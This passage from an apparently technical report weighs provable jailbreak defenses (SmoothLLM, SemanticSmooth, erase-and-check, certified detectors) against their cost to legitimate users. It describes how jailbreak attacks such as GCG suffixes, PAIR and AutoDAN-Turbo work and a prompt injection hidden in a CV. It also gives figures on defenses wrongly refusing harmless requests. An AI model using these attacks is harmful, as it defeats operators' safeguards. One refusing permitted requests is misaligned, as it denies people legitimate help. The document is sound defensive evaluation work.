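These averages don't show how widely accuracy varies between classes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured accuracy separately for each class of CIFAR-10, using networks trained on noisy pictures. At a noise level of 0.12, the smoothed network recognized 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles, a gap of 25 points. At a noise level of 1, it recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships, a gap of 46 points.

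Smoothing has this effect because it shrinks the range of inputs assigned to some classes. Suppose an input is a single number, and the base model answers A between 0 and 1 and B everywhere else. At a noise level of 0.6, the smoothed model switches from A to B for inputs inside the interval that are within 0.1 of either edge, because more than half of their noisy copies land outside it. At 0.75, this happens even at the midpoint, so the smoothed model never answers A. In a real classifier, the classes most at risk are those whose inputs sit in a small region surrounded by other classes.

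Training on noisy inputs reduces the problem but may not remove it. As Mohapatra and colleagues point out, such training rewards the network for classifying each noisy copy correctly, not for getting the vote right on each original input. Without such training, the problem is much worse. When they smoothed an ImageNet network trained only on clean pictures, using a noise level of 0.25, the accuracy of the median class fell from 78% to 10%, though the best-recognized class still reached 82%.

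If the rare or hard-to-recognize class is a tumor or a pedestrian, an average loss of five points may be unacceptable. Anyone considering smoothing should therefore ask for the accuracy on each class, with and without the defense, at the noise level they would use.

### Why average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier with a single number, the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test inputs, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high on this measure.

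Their proof uses a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. Its votes are always unanimous, so each additional copy raises the radius that the defender can certify, without limit. If the test set has two equally common classes, half of the inputs count as zero and the other half have an ever-growing radius. Sun and colleagues compared this classifier with one that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every input right. At a noise level of 1 and 99.9% confidence, the scores are:

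| Copies per input | Always the same answer | 90% of copies right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier always ranks higher, because the useful one's score cannot exceed 1.28, the radius for a 90% vote.

A developer can also raise the average radius by making the vote nearly unanimous on easy inputs and giving up on hard ones, because raising the winning share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 76%. To test this, Sun and colleagues dropped hard pictures during training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for noise that could still fool it on the easy ones. Their method had the highest average radius of those they compared on CIFAR-10. At a noise level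 of 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.562 with plain training on noisy pictures to 0.760, while clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

The new training methods can still help. In the same experiment, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, although plain training was still ahead at a radius of 0.25, by 57.6% to 54.8%. The better system therefore depends on the radius the buyer needs, and the average hides this. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of vote shares if the number of copies may vary.

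Averaging only over correctly classified inputs is even more misleading. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mohapatra and colleagues, this average rose from 0.34 to 1.80 as the noise level increased from 0.12 to 3, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 68% to about 1%.

### Network intrusion detection

Security teams use classifiers to spot attacks in network traffic, and attackers have an obvious motive to alter the input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) tests smoothing on language models that do this job. The system writes out each connection's features, such as port numbers and packet sizes, as text, and a model with 8 billion parameters classifies the traffic. Attackers can choose the size of the packets they send but not what the other computer sends back. Li therefore adds noise only to the features that attackers control directly.

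The defense was promising only when the models were trained on noisy examples. Without this training, two models certified 21% and 14% of connections on a dataset with four classes, where random guessing would get 25% right. On a dataset with three classes, they certified 33% and 57%. With the training, the four figures rose to 76%, 68%, 82% and 100%. The abstract attributes the lower figures to standard smoothing, but the detailed table shows that they come from the version with restricted noise.

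The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs was small. On the four-class dataset, accuracy was about 84% before noise training, and 82% and 79% for the two smoothed models. These figures use the answer with the most votes even when the vote was too close to certify, which happened for 8% and 14% of connections, respectively. If a system abstained in those cases, someone else would have to classify them.

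The certified percentages use a radius of 0.05, which is too small to cover the attacks in Li's threat model. There, an attacker can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale, a total distance of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. At that radius, certified accuracy on the four-class dataset falls to 69% and 55%. Li's threat model also includes changes of 0.15 per feature, which require a radius of 0.56. With 200 copies and a noise level of 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.46, so that setup can't guarantee any decision against these larger changes.

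The training recipe did not work reliably across networks. On a third dataset, of traffic from connected devices, the two models certified only 4% and 10%. Doubling the number of noisy training examples raised this to 76% and 69%, but lowered one model's result on the four-class dataset from 76% to 61%. The benefit of restricting the noise also varied. On the four-class dataset, one model certified 76% with restricted noise, against 57% for a version trained and tested with noise on every feature. On the three-class dataset, the version with noise on every feature did better, certifying 99% against 82%. A deployer would have to tune and test the defense on its own traffic.

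It should also test a simpler classifier. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, certified 74% on the connected-device data without noise training, nearly matching the better language model after tuning. It reached only 53% on the four-class dataset.

Li's test sets had only 120 to 168 connections each, with 40 from every class except one rare class, which had 8. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so a deployer needs to know the false-alarm rate, which an average over classes does not show. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, a rise of two percentage points in that rate would mean 20,000 more false alarms daily.

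## Measuring lost performance in language-model answers

A written answer can be partly wrong, whereas an image classification is either right or wrong. A defended chatbot may refuse a legitimate request, overlook one of the user's instructions, or answer a slightly different question. The most likely failure depends on how the defense alters the user's text and which version of that text the model answers.

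### How three smoothing methods produce an answer

SmoothLLM can alter its copies of a prompt in three ways. "Insert" picks a share of the characters at random and adds a random character after each. "Swap" replaces the chosen characters, and "patch" replaces one unbroken run of them. SmoothLLM then labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, using either a list of stock refusal phrases or another language model. Because it returns an answer from the majority group, an honest user always gets an answer to a damaged copy of their prompt.

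*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SemanticSmooth, which uses the language model itself to rewrite each copy of the prompt instead of adding typing errors. Each copy is rewritten in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing, or reformatting. The judge classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and the system again returns a random answer from the majority.

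The system can choose among the seven operations at random, or a small trained network can choose for each prompt. In training, the network receives a reward when the model refuses an attack and when it answers a harmless prompt correctly. Ji and colleagues found that their network mostly selected summarizing or reformatting for attacks, which changes them a lot, and correcting the spelling or changing the tense for harmless prompts, which changes them little.

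Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing combines the two approaches by damaging characters or words in each copy, then repairing the copy with one of the same seven operations. The system returns the model's answer to the original question unless the vote leads to a refusal, according to the formula in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*.

When the model answers the original prompt, honest users get exactly what an undefended model would have told them, unless the vote wrongly refuses. But the guarantee then covers only the decision to answer, and even that depends on assumptions about how attacks behave. It doesn't limit how an attacker's text can change the answer. If the job candidate hides an instruction in a CV and none of the copies leads to a refusal, the request passes the vote and the model reads the original CV, including the hidden instruction.

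The paper is inconsistent about which answer the user gets. In its worked example, a user asks for a letter in all lowercase letters. The model uses capitals when it answers a damaged copy of the prompt and lowercase when it answers the repaired copy, which the paper presents as a benefit of the repair. But under the paper's formula, the user would never see the answer to the repaired copy. A buyer should ask whether a product answers the original prompt or a copy, because answering a copy makes the answers worse, while any loss that remains when it answers the original should consist of wrong refusals.

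Robey and colleagues tried a similar change to SmoothLLM. Their variant treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if every copy produces a jailbroken answer, and otherwise answers the original prompt. They report that it followed instructions as well as the undefended model at every noise level and resisted attacks about as well as ordinary SmoothLLM. The procedure they describe can't do both, because when an attack fails on most of the copies, the variant answers the original prompt, on which the attack still works. Yet the reported success rate of suffix attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot model, fell from 58% to 0%. Either the code differed from the description or the figure measures the vote instead of the returned answer. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing avoids this problem because it blocks a request when most of the answers are refusals.

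### The loss in instruction following

The most direct comparison of these methods is *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026), which tested them on a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, along with the success rates of three attacks: GCG, which searches for a gibberish suffix; PAIR, in which another language model writes a persuasive prompt; and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies. All figures are percentages.

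| Defense | Instructions followed, no attack | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 19.4 | 32 | 60 |
| SmoothLLM | 31.3 | 12.0 | 24 | 53 |
| Erase-and-check | 34.4 | 10.3 | 6 | 34 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 42.5 | 7.4 | 26 | 52 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 56.2 | 2.4 | 14 | 46 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random choice | 52.4 | 3.1 | 20 | 52 |
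| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 58.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 38 |

SmoothLLM halved the share of instructions that the model followed and barely hindered AutoDAN-Turbo. The learned versions of the two rewriting methods lowered that share by only 5.4 and 3.6 percentage points, and they stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM did. Erase-and-check was the strongest defense against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, but it cut the model's instruction following by nearly half.

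Qwen2.5 was the newest of the four models tested, and all four are old by the standards of late 2026. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't state SmoothLLM's noise level in this comparison. With 541 prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of about four points either way, so the 1.8-point difference between the two learned methods, about ten prompts, could easily be chance.

The learned versions may also do better on this benchmark than they would elsewhere, because Ji and colleagues trained their network partly on 50 of its prompts, though not the ones they tested on. A deployer whose users ask for other things may get results closer to the random-choice rows. But the network also did well on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests it had not trained on, where GPT-4 judges whether an answer is better than one from an older model. Vicuna won 86.9% of these comparisons undefended,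 84.4% with the learned choice and 68.2% with the random one.

The paper doesn't explain the figure for erase-and-check. This defense either refuses a prompt or passes it to the model unaltered, so it can lower accuracy only by refusing. A drop of 27.2 points means that it refused at least 147 of the 541 harmless prompts. An oversensitive detector could do that, but earlier tests by Ji and colleagues give reason for doubt. In those tests, with GPT-3.5 as the model, erase-and-check flagged only 3.1% of this benchmark's prompts, yet accuracy fell by 12.7 points. Refusals can't account for the whole drop, so something else must have differed between the runs with and without the defense. Reporting refusals and wrong answers separately would expose such discrepancies.

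### Why SmoothLLM's designers found a smaller loss

Robey and colleagues describe the performance loss from their method as "small, though non-negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a model following half as many instructions. Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks and settings.

The evaluation relied partly on multiple-choice tests, in which guessing hides some of the damage. PIQA, for example, has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. With 20 copies and patches covering 5% of the characters, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Guessing alone gets 50%, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. With swaps and two copies, it scored 55.1%.

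Their other two multiple-choice tests left even less room to measure a loss. OpenBookQA, a science test, has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Llama 2 scored 33.8% undefended and between 22.8% and 24.8% with swaps at the same noise level, no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, it scored 51.6% undefended, close to what guessing would achieve. The paper singles out these two tests as ones where defended and undefended performance are particularly close.

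In the PIQA test with 5% patches, accuracy rose with the number of copies, from 58.0% with two to 70.3% with 20. If the system had returned the answer to one random copy, as SmoothLLM does, extra copies would have made no difference on harmless questions. The test therefore probably chose the answer option by a vote across the copies. A chatbot that writes free text can't pool its answers that way, so the two-copy results are a better guide to what its users would get.

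The noise level matters just as much. Robey and colleagues call the loss manageable when no more than 5% of characters change, while Ji and colleagues tested SmoothLLM at 10%. In a 200-character prompt, random swaps leave the 24-character phrase "in all lowercase letters" intact in about 60% of copies at a noise level of 2%, 27% at 5%, and 7% at 10%. Language models can read through many misspellings, so a damaged phrase is not always lost, but the risk of losing it rises quickly with the noise level.

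Patches reduce performance less than scattered swaps because the altered characters are all in one place. A patch of 20 characters leaves the same phrase intact in about 76% of copies, compared with 7% for 20 scattered swaps. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Vicuna followed 46.8% of instructions without a defense, 29.2% with patches and 18.7% with swaps. But patches also leave more of an attacker's text intact. Robey and colleagues report that, with two copies and 10% noise, suffix attacks on Vicuna succeeded 39.8% of the time with patches and 13.9% with swaps. A seller who quotes the benign performance of one setting and the attack resistance of another is describing a combination that neither setting provides.

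Performance falls most on tasks where single words matter. With swaps, Vicuna's score on the instruction-following benchmark fell by 60% of its original value, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 32%. A model that misses the word "lowercase" can still write a pleasant letter, which may be rated well for general quality but will fail an automatic check for capitals.

Rewriting a prompt can change its instructions. One example from Ji and colleagues is a request for a film review entirely in English and in lowercase. The summarized version kept the lowercase requirement but dropped the English one, and the past-tense version began "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. These errors are harder to spot than scrambled letters because the rewritten prompt usually reads well.

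### False refusals and poorer answers

Instruction-following scores don't distinguish refusals from bad answers. Two studies isolate refusals by using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven models on 500 such prompts, with and without several defenses. One prompt asks how to kill a mosquito. SmoothLLM raised the refusal rate of Llama 3 from 19% to 36% and that of GPT-4 from 9% to 12%. Half of the prompts came from the source dataset's "controversial" category, so some refusals may have been justified.

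The same study found almost no change in scores on 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam. GPT-4 stayed at 77% and Llama 3 went from 66% to 65%. These scores are weak evidence about SmoothLLM as a product, because Mai and colleagues gave the models the unaltered question along with two altered copies and scored the results together. But they do show that a defended model can score about as well as an undefended one on an exam while refusing far more legitimate requests.

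Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, repeated the exercise with newer models, using the 250 harmless prompts in a test called XSTest. With SmoothLLM, false refusals by Qwen3.5-4B rose from 2.4% to 10.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 8.0% to 10.0%, a difference of five prompts. Another language model also scored the answers for relevance, quality and helpfulness, and these scores showed losses that a count of refusals would mostly have missed. The average score fell from 76.4% to 60.1% for Qwen and from 76.0% to 66.6% for Llama. Qwen's answers mostly stayed on topic, with relevance falling from 95.5% to 89.2%, but their quality score fell from 67.3% to 45.5%.

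Erase-and-check had the opposite profile in this study, and the result depended heavily on the model. False refusals barely changed with Qwen, at 2.8%, but reached 46.8% with Llama, so a refusal rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

SmoothLLM also made both models more likely to help people who directly asked for something harmful. Qwen gave harmful help on 3.7% of XSTest's openly harmful prompts without the defense and 11.5% with it. For Llama, the figures were 2.5% and 8.0%. A plausible reason is that the defense's random changes sometimes garble the words that let the model recognize a dangerous request. SmoothLLM did lower the average success rate of nine jailbreak attacks on Llama from 34% to 20%. A deployer who measures only jailbreaks would see that improvement and miss the rise in harmful answers to direct requests.

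### Code, mathematics, long documents, retrieval and agents

None of the papers that introduced these three smoothing methods measured benign performance on coding, mathematical problems or long documents. There also appear to be no published results elsewhere for smoothing on coding or worked mathematics. The closest test is the handful of mathematical subjects in the multiple-choice exam that Mai and colleagues used. This gap is serious because companies sell language models for these tasks.

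The losses are probably large, because a reader can usually guess a misspelled word from its context but not a changed digit. If a word problem contains five two-digit numbers, random swaps leave all of them correct in about 60% of copies at a 5% noise level and about 35% at 10%. SmoothLLM then returns the answer to one copy, which may correctly solve a problem with the wrong numbers. Code has the same weakness, because one changed character in a variable name or an operator can alter what a program does. Repairing the copy won't help if the altered version looks as sensible as the original. A method that rewrites a long contract as a summary may leave out the clause the user is asking about.

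There is better evidence for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, a defense that does not change the user's question. It has the model process each retrieved passage separately and then combines the results, so a malicious passage can influence only its own result. The radius here is a number of passages, and the certificate covers any attack that corrupts that many or fewer.

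When one of ten passages was malicious, RobustRAG achieved a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions about the news. On two sets of open-ended questions, it achieved 31% to 38% and 26% to 36%. Without an attack, the defense hardly changed performance in most of the question-answering tests, while in biography writing it reduced performance by 1.2% in the best case and by no more than 10% in most others. These losses are far smaller than SmoothLLM's, probably because RobustRAG leaves the text intact. The defense is naturally weak on questions that require the model to combine information from two passages, since the model never reads them together. The certificate also doesn't cover jailbreaks that a user writes into the question.

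There is little evidence about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software along the way. Mia and colleagues ran their tests inside an agent system with tools and memory, but their benign scores come from short XSTest questions, not completed tasks. Small losses could add up over a long task. If smoothing spoils 2% of steps and the agent never recovers, a 20-step task succeeds only about two-thirds of the time.

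### Measuring the loss before deployment

A deployer can settle most of these questions by testing the defense on its own tasks. The test should compare the same model version with and without the defense, under the same system instructions and output limits. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also run the undefended model twice to see how much variation to expect without any defense.

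The tester should fix the settings before looking at the test results, including the noise level, the number of copies, the way of altering them, the voting threshold and the judge. Any tuning should use a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, luck will partly determine which setting is chosen. In their headline comparison of attacks, Robey and colleagues tried a range of noise levels and numbers of copies and plotted the best results. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but it doesn't show how one fixed product would perform. Attack resistance and benign performance have to be measured on the same configuration.

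Most of the prompts should come from the deployer's real work and have answers that a program or a specialist can check. Some prompts should depend on a number, a name, a negation or a format, since those reveal damage that general quality scores miss. If a language model grades the answers, the tester should shuffle them and hide which system wrote each one, and people should check a sample of the grades. The tester should record wrong answers, full refusals and partial refusals separately.

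Measuring false refusals requires a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, plus examples from the deployer's own field, such as the questions about overdoses that a pharmacy's chatbot gets every day. The resulting rate applies only to such prompts, so it needs to be weighted by their share of traffic. If they make up 1% of a company's traffic and the defense adds 7.6 percentage points of false refusals on them, as SmoothLLM did with Qwen3.5-4B, the company will turn away about eight more legitimate requests in every 10,000. Ordinary prompts need testing too, because refusing even 0.5% of them would turn away more requests than that. Testing openly harmful requests will show whether the defense has weakened the model's own refusals.

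Both systems should answer the same prompts, which allows a much more precise comparison than two separate samples would. Let n be the number of prompts, b the number that only the undefended system gets right, and c the number that only the defended system gets right. The loss and its 95% margin of error are then

loss = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a test with 541 prompts finds a net loss of 20 correct answers, or 3.7 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 5 points if the defense made 20 correct answers wrong and corrected none, but from about 0 to 7 if it made 60 wrong and corrected 40. In the second case, the tester can't be sure how much harm the defense does. Published averages aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so a buyer should ask the seller for the results on each prompt. Measuring a refusal rate of 2% to within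 one point either way takes about 750 prompts.

The deployer should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents another provable defense for retrieval systems, defines its goal as the lowest attack success rate among systems whose accuracy stays above a user-set minimum. This rules out a defense that succeeds by refusing everything. The deployer can write the same condition into a contract. It should require the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to be above the minimum, so that a seller can't pass by testing on too few prompts.

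## Applying the guarantee only to a harmful-request detector

A deployer can avoid most of the damage to answers by applying the provable defense only to the detector. The detector reads the altered copies of a prompt and decides whether the request is harmful. If not, the answering model receives the original text and responds exactly as it would without the defense. Honest users are then affected only by the delay and any wrong refusals by the detector.

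The guarantee also becomes narrower, covering only the detector's label and not what the answering model does afterwards. If the detector misses a harmful request in its original form, the only remaining protection is the answering model's training to refuse.

### Why a label is easier to certify than an answer

Chen and colleagues certified a detector because the available certificates are too weak for anything else. Under the masking formula, if a defense hides 10% of tokens and an attacker alters two tokens, the guaranteed score is at most 1%, even if the original score was 100%. Such a guarantee would be useless for a chatbot's answers, because it would mean only that at least 1% of them are safe.

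For a detector, flagging 1% of a prompt's copies can be enough, because the deployer can choose to refuse any prompt that reaches that threshold. But this works only if the detector almost never flags any copy of a harmless prompt.

### A certified radius of two tokens

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label requests as safe or unsafe, and to choose "safe" whenever a request was unclear. They preferred this to Llama Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, which raised more false alarms in their tests. They made copies of each prompt in which every token had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. A second model tried to repair each copy before GPT-4o read it. The score is the share of copies that GPT-4o labels unsafe. They certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful AdvBench requests, using a million copies of each.

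To do this, the system has to flag any prompt whose score reaches 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius at higher thresholds for detectors built on three models, including GPT-4o. The last column gives the largest radius any prompt could get at each threshold, calculated with the masking formula.

| Score at which the system flags a prompt | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement | Largest possible radius, masking |
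|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 10% noise, each additional altered token divides the guaranteed score by ten. A deployer who refuses only when the detector flags at least a tenth of the copies (a threshold of 0.1) therefore gets no guarantee from this setup against even one altered token.

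The low threshold is also hard to use in practice because the certificate applies to the exact score, which a running system can only estimate from a sample of copies. If an attack pushes the score down to the threshold, a system that runs 1,000 copies has only a 4.5% chance of flagging even one. Running 100,000 copies raises that chance to 99%, but a system that refused after a single flag in 100,000 copies would also refuse many harmless prompts. If random changes make a harmless prompt look harmful once in 100,000 copies on average, the system would refuse it 63% of the time.

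### What the threshold says about false refusals

It would be easy to mistake 0.000046 for a false-refusal rate of 0.0046%. Chen and colleagues arrived at the number by running 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts from MTBench, a benchmark of ordinary chat questions. When the detector flags none of the copies, the prompt's true score could still be slightly above zero. With 99% confidence, it is at most

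1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) = 0.000046

The threshold is therefore the highest score that such a prompt could plausibly have. It describes the copies of one prompt, so it isn't a false-refusal rate, which is a share of prompts. Chen and colleagues observed no false alarms, but they tested on the same prompts they had used to choose the threshold, so the test wasn't independent. They acknowledge that the result doesn't establish a false-positive rate of zero.

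Measuring how often the system refuses harmless prompts would take a separate sample of prompts from real users. If the system refuses none of n harmless prompts, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 300 million runs of the detector at 100,000 copies per prompt.

The sample used to set the threshold also has to resemble the prompts the detector will see in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model it was monitoring. Setting its threshold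 on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but also cut the average share of jailbreak prompts it caught on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. These detectors have no certificates, but a certified detector also needs a threshold, so its designers can make the same mistake.

Even real traffic may contain too few of the harmless prompts that defenses tend to refuse. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defenses that refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions on average. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, the same defenses raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

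### Why a correct detector cannot have a large radius

Better mathematics would not make the radius much larger for short requests, because a few changed words can make a harmful request harmless. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the repair model changed a request for instructions to "hack into" a corporate network to one about how to "log into" it. A certificate that covered this change would require the system to refuse people who ask for help logging in at work.

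Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the radius from this. A request's critical set is the tokens that make it recognizably harmful. If the set contains K tokens, a detector that always judges correctly must change its label once all K have changed, so its radius can be at most K − 1. For example, if a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, each one token long, K is 2 and the radius can be at most 1. Across the 50 AdvBench requests, the limit averaged 2.12 tokens, only slightly above the 2.02 that the GPT-4o detector achieved.

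The 2.12 is an estimate. The researchers marked the essential words themselves, with no second reader, and someone else might have chosen differently. A limit one token higher would still be far below the 20 tokens that the attacks in the same study add to a prompt.

A detector can exceed the limit by misclassifying requests. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to repair masked copies for a detector based on Llama 3, the average radius rose to 2.76. They explain that GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context after the words that made it harmful are gone. This guessing makes the certificate larger, but it could also lead the system to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A large radius on short requests is therefore a reason for a buyer to test for false refusals.

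More noise doesn't help either. With the original repair model and masking, the Llama 3 detector's average radius fell from 1.82 tokens at 10% noise to 0.94 at 50% and 0.12 at 90%, because heavier masking more often hides the few words that reveal the harm.

The limit is different when attackers add text instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues point out that "tell me how to make a bomb" is harmful, but that adding "Do not answer this" arguably makes it benign. Erase-and-check has to refuse both versions, because it removes the added words and finds the original request. It would also refuse a teacher who pastes in a dangerous question and adds a short request for help explaining to a pupil why it is dangerous. These refusals follow from the guarantee, so a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent them.

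### Erase-and-check on harmful and harmless prompts

Erase-and-check refuses a prompt if the detector flags any shortened version, so it also needs a detector that almost never flags harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested it with Llama 2, which they instructed to classify requests, and with DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. The table gives the results for protection against strings of up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt.

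| Detector | Harmful requests certified | Harmless prompts allowed through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 92% of 520 | 97% of 520 |
| DistilBERT | 100% of 120 | 98% of 120 |

These are good results on an easy test. The researchers got the harmless prompts by asking ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life. The harmful ones came from AdvBench and include requests to write a bomb-making guide or hack into a network. Few real users' prompts are so clearly harmless or harmful. DistilBERT had also trained on 400 other prompts from each collection, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart by style as well as by harmfulness. Even for requests like those in AdvBench, detecting all 120 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%.

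The harmless prompts were also short, averaging about 14 tokens. Most ran out of text before the method could erase 20 tokens, so they went through fewer than 21 meaningful checks. The same problem affects the results for strings inserted anywhere in a prompt. There, DistilBERT allowed 98.3% of harmless prompts through whether the maximum string length was 10, 20 or 30 tokens, but raising the maximum added few checks. A 14-token prompt has 95 shortened versions at a maximum of 10 tokens and only 105 at 20 or 30. For prompts of several hundred words, the number of checks would keep growing with the maximum, so longer protection might block more harmless prompts.

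Later tests by other researchers found much larger losses, including the 46.8% false-refusal rate with Llama in *SoK*. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports that, besides the drop for Qwen2.5, the defense cut the share of instructions followed from 38.1% to 19.3% for Vicuna, from 36.6% to 17.2% for Llama 2, and from 63.2% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5. If refusals caused the entire loss and were equally likely on easy and hard prompts, the defense refused about 25% to 53% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model. Refusals may not have been the only cause, but a deployer should repeat the test on its own traffic before planning on the 2% to 3% that Kumar and colleagues measured.

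### How errors add up over many checks

If each check has a probability e of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, and the errors are independent, then n checks produce a false-refusal rate of

1 − (1 − e)^n

This explains the 19% figure for 21 checks with a 1% error rate each. That error rate is realistic, since *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary requests (1.4%) in a single check. At that rate, 21 independent checks would refuse 25% of ordinary requests.

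However, the errors are rarely independent. If the detector made its mistakes on the same prompts in every check, the 21 checks together would refuse 1% of harmless prompts, the same as a single check. In the worst case, no two checks would err on the same prompt, and they would refuse 21%. Independent errors give a rate close to that worst case, so correlation between errors could lower the rate a lot but raise it only slightly.

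Errors probably cluster on sensitive topics. Suppose that 10% of harmless prompts touch on these topics, and that each check wrongly flags 10% of those prompts and none of the others. The average error rate per check is still 1%. If the errors within the sensitive group are independent, the 21 checks refuse 89% of that group, or 8.9% of all harmless prompts. The overall rate is less than half of the 19% expected without clustering, but almost all harmless prompts on these topics get refused.

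*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) suggests which users would be wrongly refused most often. The filters it examined often misjudged historical or medical discussions containing terms like "bomb", "commit suicide" or "Nazi party". A history teacher or a nurse may run into refusals every day, while most other users never see one.

The detector's instructions and training also affect how errors add up. Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete, which should stop it from flagging fragments such as "How do I kill a". An off-the-shelf detector has neither this instruction nor DistilBERT's training on shortened prompts.

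A deployer can measure the correlation directly by recording the result of every check on a sample of harmless prompts and comparing the actual refusal rate with the rate the formula predicts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes this comparison for systems that combine different safeguards.

### How many flagged requests are legitimate

Harmful requests are a small minority on most services, so even a low false-refusal rate can mean that most refused requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If the detector flags 92% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of the others, as erase-and-check did with Llama 2, it will stop 920 harmful requests and refuse 29,970 legitimate ones, which are 97% of everything it flags.

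The share depends on how common harmful requests are, which deployers seldom know precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating the share for a range of plausible harmful-request rates, with a false-alarm rate that reflects the deployer's own traffic. The table does this for a detector that catches 92% of harmful requests.

| False-refusal rate | 1 in 10,000 requests harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
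|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 84% of flagged requests legitimate | 35% | 5% |
| 3% | 99.7% | 97% | 76% |
| 19% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

Uncertified classifiers now in commercial use can match the top row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. That figure includes any harmful requests it stopped, so the false-refusal rate was at most 0.05%. No published test shows a certified detector coming close to this rate on real traffic.

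The calculation still overstates the detector's benefit, because the answering model would have refused many of the harmful requests anyway. If it would have refused 90% of the 920 in the example, the detector prevents only 92 harmful answers a day and refuses about 326 legitimate requests for each one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm: the operator of a service that could help someone make a biological weapon might accept it, but a shop running a customer-service chatbot would not.

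One remedy is to check flagged requests more closely instead of refusing them outright. Anthropic's system does this, with a first check that uses little compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. But if the second classifier can clear a request that the certified detector flagged, an attacker only has to fool the second classifier, and the certificate no longer protects anything. To keep the guarantee, the deployer must either certify the second check as well or handle every flagged request in a way that is safe whatever it contains, such as passing it to a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

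## Pricing the extra computation

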